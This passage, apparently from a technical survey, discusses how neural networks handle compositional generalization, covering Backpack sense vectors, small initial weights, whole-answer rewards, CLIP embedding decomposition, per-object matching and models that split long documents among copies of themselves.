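Suppose "bank" has two sense vectors, (2, 0) for the shore and (0, 2) for the institution. To keep the example small, "river" has only the vector (1, 0) and "savings" only (0, 1). The next word is either "flooded", with output vector (1, 0), or "lends", with (0, 1). After "river bank", let the weights be 0.5 for "river", 0.9 for the shore and 0.1 for the institution. The sum is

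0.5(1, 0) + 0.9(2, 0) + 0.1(0, 2) = (2.3, 0.2)

so "flooded" scores 2.3 and "lends" scores 0.2, which gives "flooded" a probability of 89%. After "savings bank", with the last two weights exchanged, the sum is (0.2, 2.3) and "lends" has 89%.

| Phrase | Output vector | Probability of "lends" | The same without the institution sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| river bank | (2.3, 0.2) | 11% | 9% |
| savings bank | (0.2, 2.3) | 89% | 57% |

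The last column shows the design's main attraction, which is that we can calculate exactly how replacing the institution sense with (0, 0) affects every prediction. This is possible because the weights depend on the words and not on the sense vectors. In an ordinary transformer, changing one vector also changes the attention weights in later layers.

This is still not an additive decomposition as defined earlier, because a word's total contribution changes with the weights. But that contribution is always a mixture of a few fixed vectors, whereas in BERT's exact sum the directions of the terms also depend on context.

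This scheme handles ambiguous words well if each word has enough sense vectors for its meanings, but idioms are harder. To score "funeral" after "kicked the bucket", the model takes the dot product of each sense vector with the output vector for "funeral", multiplies it by that sense's weight, and adds up the results. If none of the sense vectors of "kicked", "the" and "bucket" has a positive dot product with that output vector, no choice of weights can make the score positive. The model must therefore store the idiom as a sense of one of its words, such as a "death" sense of "bucket" that gets a large weight only after "kicked the". This is much like the semanticists' answer that English has two words spelled "crane". Every idiom stored this way takes up room that the word's ordinary meanings could use.

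*Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) applied the same formula to Chinese characters, where the problem is more common. For example, the usual word for "thing" combines the characters for "east" and "west".

The formula also shifts much of the difficulty to computing the weights. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same sense vectors, so only the weights can distinguish them. The network that computes the weights processes the text in context like any other network, and the formula does not ensure that it will produce suitable weights for a new combination.

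### Smaller weights and simpler rules

When Ontañón and colleagues rewrote their transformer in different software, they couldn't reproduce some of their results until they had matched details such as the size of the network's initial random weights. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, found that the size of these weights can determine whether a network learns reusable parts.

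Their main task has four operations: a adds 5, b adds 1, c subtracts 2 and d subtracts 8. The network receives a number followed by two operations, so "23 a b" should give 23 + 5 + 1 = 29. Training covered 14 of the 16 possible pairs, and the test used the other two, "c d" and "d c". The researchers varied the size of the initial weights and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training.

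With large initial weights, the network memorised its training examples and did badly even on new numbers with familiar pairs. With medium weights, it handled familiar pairs but failed on the two new pairs. With small weights, it solved the new pairs too. Some networks in between usually gave "c d" and "d c" the same wrong answer. They had learned that order doesn't matter without learning what each operation does.

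To see how the successful networks worked, Zhang and colleagues blocked the influence of the second operation. "23 a" and "27 b" both lead to 28, and in these networks such inputs produced similar vectors. In networks that failed on the new pairs of operations, the vectors had little in common. So the successful networks appear to have carried out the two operations one after the other, while the others had learned each pair of operations as a unit. The successful networks' weights had also gathered along a few directions, which makes a network behave like a smaller one with less room for memorised exceptions.

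Small initial weights with strong weight decay also gave better results on other tasks, including COGS and a SCAN test in which "turn left" appeared in training only by itself. On COGS, the advantage on new combinations remained even when models trained with either setting got over 99% of familiar sentences right. Another test used an image generator trained on small red, small blue and large red triangles and on large blue circles. When asked for a small red circle, the generator drew a triangle if it had started training with the usual initial weights, and a circle if it had started with smaller ones.

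Under additive decomposition, the four training combinations settle where the small red circle should go:

small red circle = large blue circle − small blue triangle − large red triangle + 2 × small red triangle

But a network could also fit the same pictures by drawing a circle only when the object is both large and blue. Smaller weights evidently made the network less likely to learn that rule.

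A network has to memorise idioms, so a preference for simple rules could make it worse at handling them. When Zhang and colleagues trained a medium-sized version of GPT-2 on 40 billion tokens of computer code and encyclopedia text, smaller initial weights improved its predictions overall. That is reassuring, but idioms are rare enough that the average could hide worse predictions on them. Using smaller initial weights adds no computation to a training run, though finding good settings takes several runs.

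### Rewarding whole answers

Ordinary training rewards a model for each correct token, so an answer that uses the wrong rule can still earn most of the credit. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, judged complete answers instead. They started with Llama 3.1-8B and a similar model from the Qwen family, already fine-tuned on each benchmark. For each training question, the model produced eight answers, and each answer received a reward of 1 if it was entirely correct and 0 otherwise. The update for each answer depends on

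(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of the eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so correct answers get +1.73 and wrong ones get −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more probable. A second version of the reward gave partial credit for the right elements and for the right structure. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama.

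| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | Reward for correct answers | Reward with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer outputs | 11.9 | 18.5 | 23.4 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0 | 71.5 | 70.7 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.9 |
| CFQ | 81.1 | 83.1 | 83.9 |

In Fu and Liu's experiments, reinforcement learning with partial credit raised the fine-tuned model's single-attempt accuracy on longer SCAN commands from 11.0% to 23.9%. But the model could already produce many of these answers before this training. When it was given ten attempts per command, at least one was right for 23.8% of commands before the training and 24.4% after. So the training mostly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, and did little to extend the range of commands it could handle.

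This fits a second finding, that the fine-tuned model's mistakes contained more fragments common in the training answers than did the mistakes of the models trained on rewards. Ordinary fine-tuning had apparently encouraged the model to fall back on familiar fragments.

These rewards let the vectors depend on context, so there is no reason to expect trouble with idioms or ambiguous words. The gains appeared on all four benchmarks, but Fu and Liu trained a separate model for each, and nobody knows whether training on one would help with another. The method also requires generating eight answers per question and having a way to check whether an answer is correct. Checking is easy for a database query but much harder for an essay.

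### Rebuilding an image embedding from words

Other methods leave a trained network unchanged and look for the parts in its embeddings. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRACE, which rebuilds a CLIP image embedding as a weighted sum of the text vectors for words such as "clock" or "volcano". GRACE first compares the image with each of about 18,000 words. A small network then suppresses irrelevant words, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Finally, a rotation that is the same for all images moves the sum into the region where image embeddings lie.

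Earlier methods aimed to reproduce each embedding exactly. GRACE aims only to keep each rebuilt embedding closer to its own original than to other images' embeddings, and to keep two rebuilt embeddings about as similar to each other as their originals were.

The list of weights is much easier to understand than the embedding, and it can reveal unwanted associations. For pictures of rickshaws, the word with the largest weight was "tokyo". But the rebuilt embedding loses a good deal of information. The table compares image classification accuracy using the original and rebuilt embeddings.

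| Images | Original embedding | Rebuilt embedding |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (everyday objects and animals) | 61.9% | 48.0% |
| Food101 (dishes) | 80.9% | 62.7% |
| Flowers102 (flower species) | 63.4% | 32.1% |

GRACE learned its decomposition from ImageNet, so the other two rows test whether it carries over to new material. It kept about three quarters of the original accuracy on food and half on flowers, which was better than an earlier method trained the same way. Results also depend on the word list. With a different list of 15,000 phrases, accuracy on flowers fell further, to 25%.

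Peirone and colleagues report that GRACE's video similarity scores correlate better with human judgements than those from the original embeddings (56.3 compared with 51.7). But the score for the original embeddings compares one video's embedding with the other video's caption, while GRACE's score compares its weights for the two videos directly. When GRACE's rebuilt embeddings were also compared with captions, the correlation was only 41.5. GRACE's higher correlation may therefore be due as much to comparing video with video as to the decomposition.

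A list of single words also can't express binding. Uselis and colleagues found that part of a CLIP embedding shows which colour goes with which shape, and a sum of word vectors leaves that part out. Adding "red cube" to the list would help, but the list would then need an entry for every combination.

Ambiguous words are also a problem. The text encoder embeds "crane" without a sentence to show whether it means the bird or the machine, so one vector has to represent both. The image usually makes the meaning clear, but the weight for "crane" doesn't preserve it, and only other words, such as "feathers", can show which meaning applies.

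### One vector per object

A system can keep several vectors if using a single one is the problem. Prakash and colleagues tested this on 1,000 computer-generated scenes, with searches such as "a photo of a large red rubber sphere and a small blue metallic cube". Ordinary CLIP embeddings placed the right image among the first ten results for 23.0% of searches.

They then embedded the description of each object separately. These vectors were nearly perfect for finding single objects by their attributes, but averaging the vectors for all the objects in a search reduced the success rate to 9.4%. This result is compatible with the finding that CLIP's scene embeddings are close to sums of object vectors, because Uselis and colleagues estimated those vectors from whole scenes. Separately embedded phrases don't necessarily add up to the embedding of the full caption, and even a small error matters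 when hundreds of scenes contain similar objects.

The alternative is to keep the object vectors separate. CLIP first produces a shortlist of images. The system then pairs each object in the search with a different object in the image, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity. An image of a blue cube and a red sphere scores poorly in a search for a red cube and a blue sphere, because neither of its objects matches. With this method, the right image came first for 68.3% of searches, compared with 5.0% for ordinary CLIP. On photographs with hand-written annotations, the figure rose from 9.1% to 72.5%.

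These scores are much higher than a practical system would achieve. Prakash and colleagues took the object vectors for the images from written annotations of each scene, not from the images themselves, and they wrote the searches from the same annotations. The right scene therefore always matched perfectly if it was on the shortlist. A related matching method scored 68.2% whether only the first result counted or any of the first ten, which suggests that nearly all the remaining failures occurred because CLIP had left the right image off the shortlist. The experiment shows that matching solves the binding problem once someone has a correct list of objects. A practical system would need software to find and describe the objects, and that software would make mistakes.

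Separate vectors also take more storage and computation. A search for five objects in an image with five objects takes 25 comparisons instead of one, so the system applies them only to a shortlist. Because the encoder embeds each description separately, it can't use "ball" to decide whether "bat" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Encoding the full caption avoids this problem, as does the grid of words and image patches that Kang and colleagues proposed, because the grid's word vectors come from the whole caption.

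### Dividing the problem outside the network

A program around a language model can separate the parts of a problem without separating anything in the model's vectors. For example, in the software described earlier, Alex Zhang and colleagues (not the Zhang of the study on initial weights) let a model pass pieces of a long document to copies of itself. Besides the tests with longer tasks, they compared two models on eight difficult benchmarks with long documents. The table gives the average scores.

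| Setting | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| Inside the software | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| After practice on other, shorter tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| After practice on tasks invented for these benchmarks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
| After imitating worked solutions to invented tasks | not tested | 58.5 |

The software helped the stronger model and harmed the weaker one. Dividing a problem takes skill, and the weaker model often used its turns without making useful progress, reaching the 40-turn limit in 35% of attempts.

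Practice on shorter tasks added only 2.4 points for the stronger model, because those tasks required dividing the work differently. The larger gains came from tasks that Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, had invented after studying separate examples from each benchmark. These tasks had different contents but could be solved by the same method. The score of 58.5 is therefore evidence that a model can apply a familiar strategy to new material, but not that it can work out a strategy for an unfamiliar kind of problem.

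Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the model could combine whole solutions. They selected 87 problems that the trained model solved 97.5% of the time and joined them in chains of four, where each correct answer unlocked the next problem. If joining the problems added no difficulty, the model should finish about 0.975⁴ = 90% of the chains, but it finished 55.2%. Advising it to hand the remaining problems to a fresh copy of the whole system lowered the rate to 47.2%. After training on examples of this strategy, it finished 77.5%. The model therefore needed training in combining the parts, even though every part was familiar and a program could keep them completely separate.

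The approach requires substantial computation. Before training on worked solutions, the stronger model read an average of about 700,000 tokens per problem, including those read by its copies. Training reduced this to about 320,000, mainly because the model needed fewer turns.

Within each piece, the model uses context as usual, so most idioms and many ambiguous words cause no difficulty. But context can be lost between pieces. If one piece introduces a "crane" on a building site and the next only mentions "the crane", the second copy of the model has to guess whether it is a machine or a bird, unless the code passes the earlier information along. The results on ExpertLongBench, a benchmark of long professional documents, may reflect this kind of loss. Putting the untrained models inside the software lowered the weaker one's score from 52.2 to 25.6 and the stronger one's from 58.2 to 53.1.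 The stronger model reached 71.2 after training on worked solutions, so the loss isn't inevitable for a model that has learned how to divide such documents.
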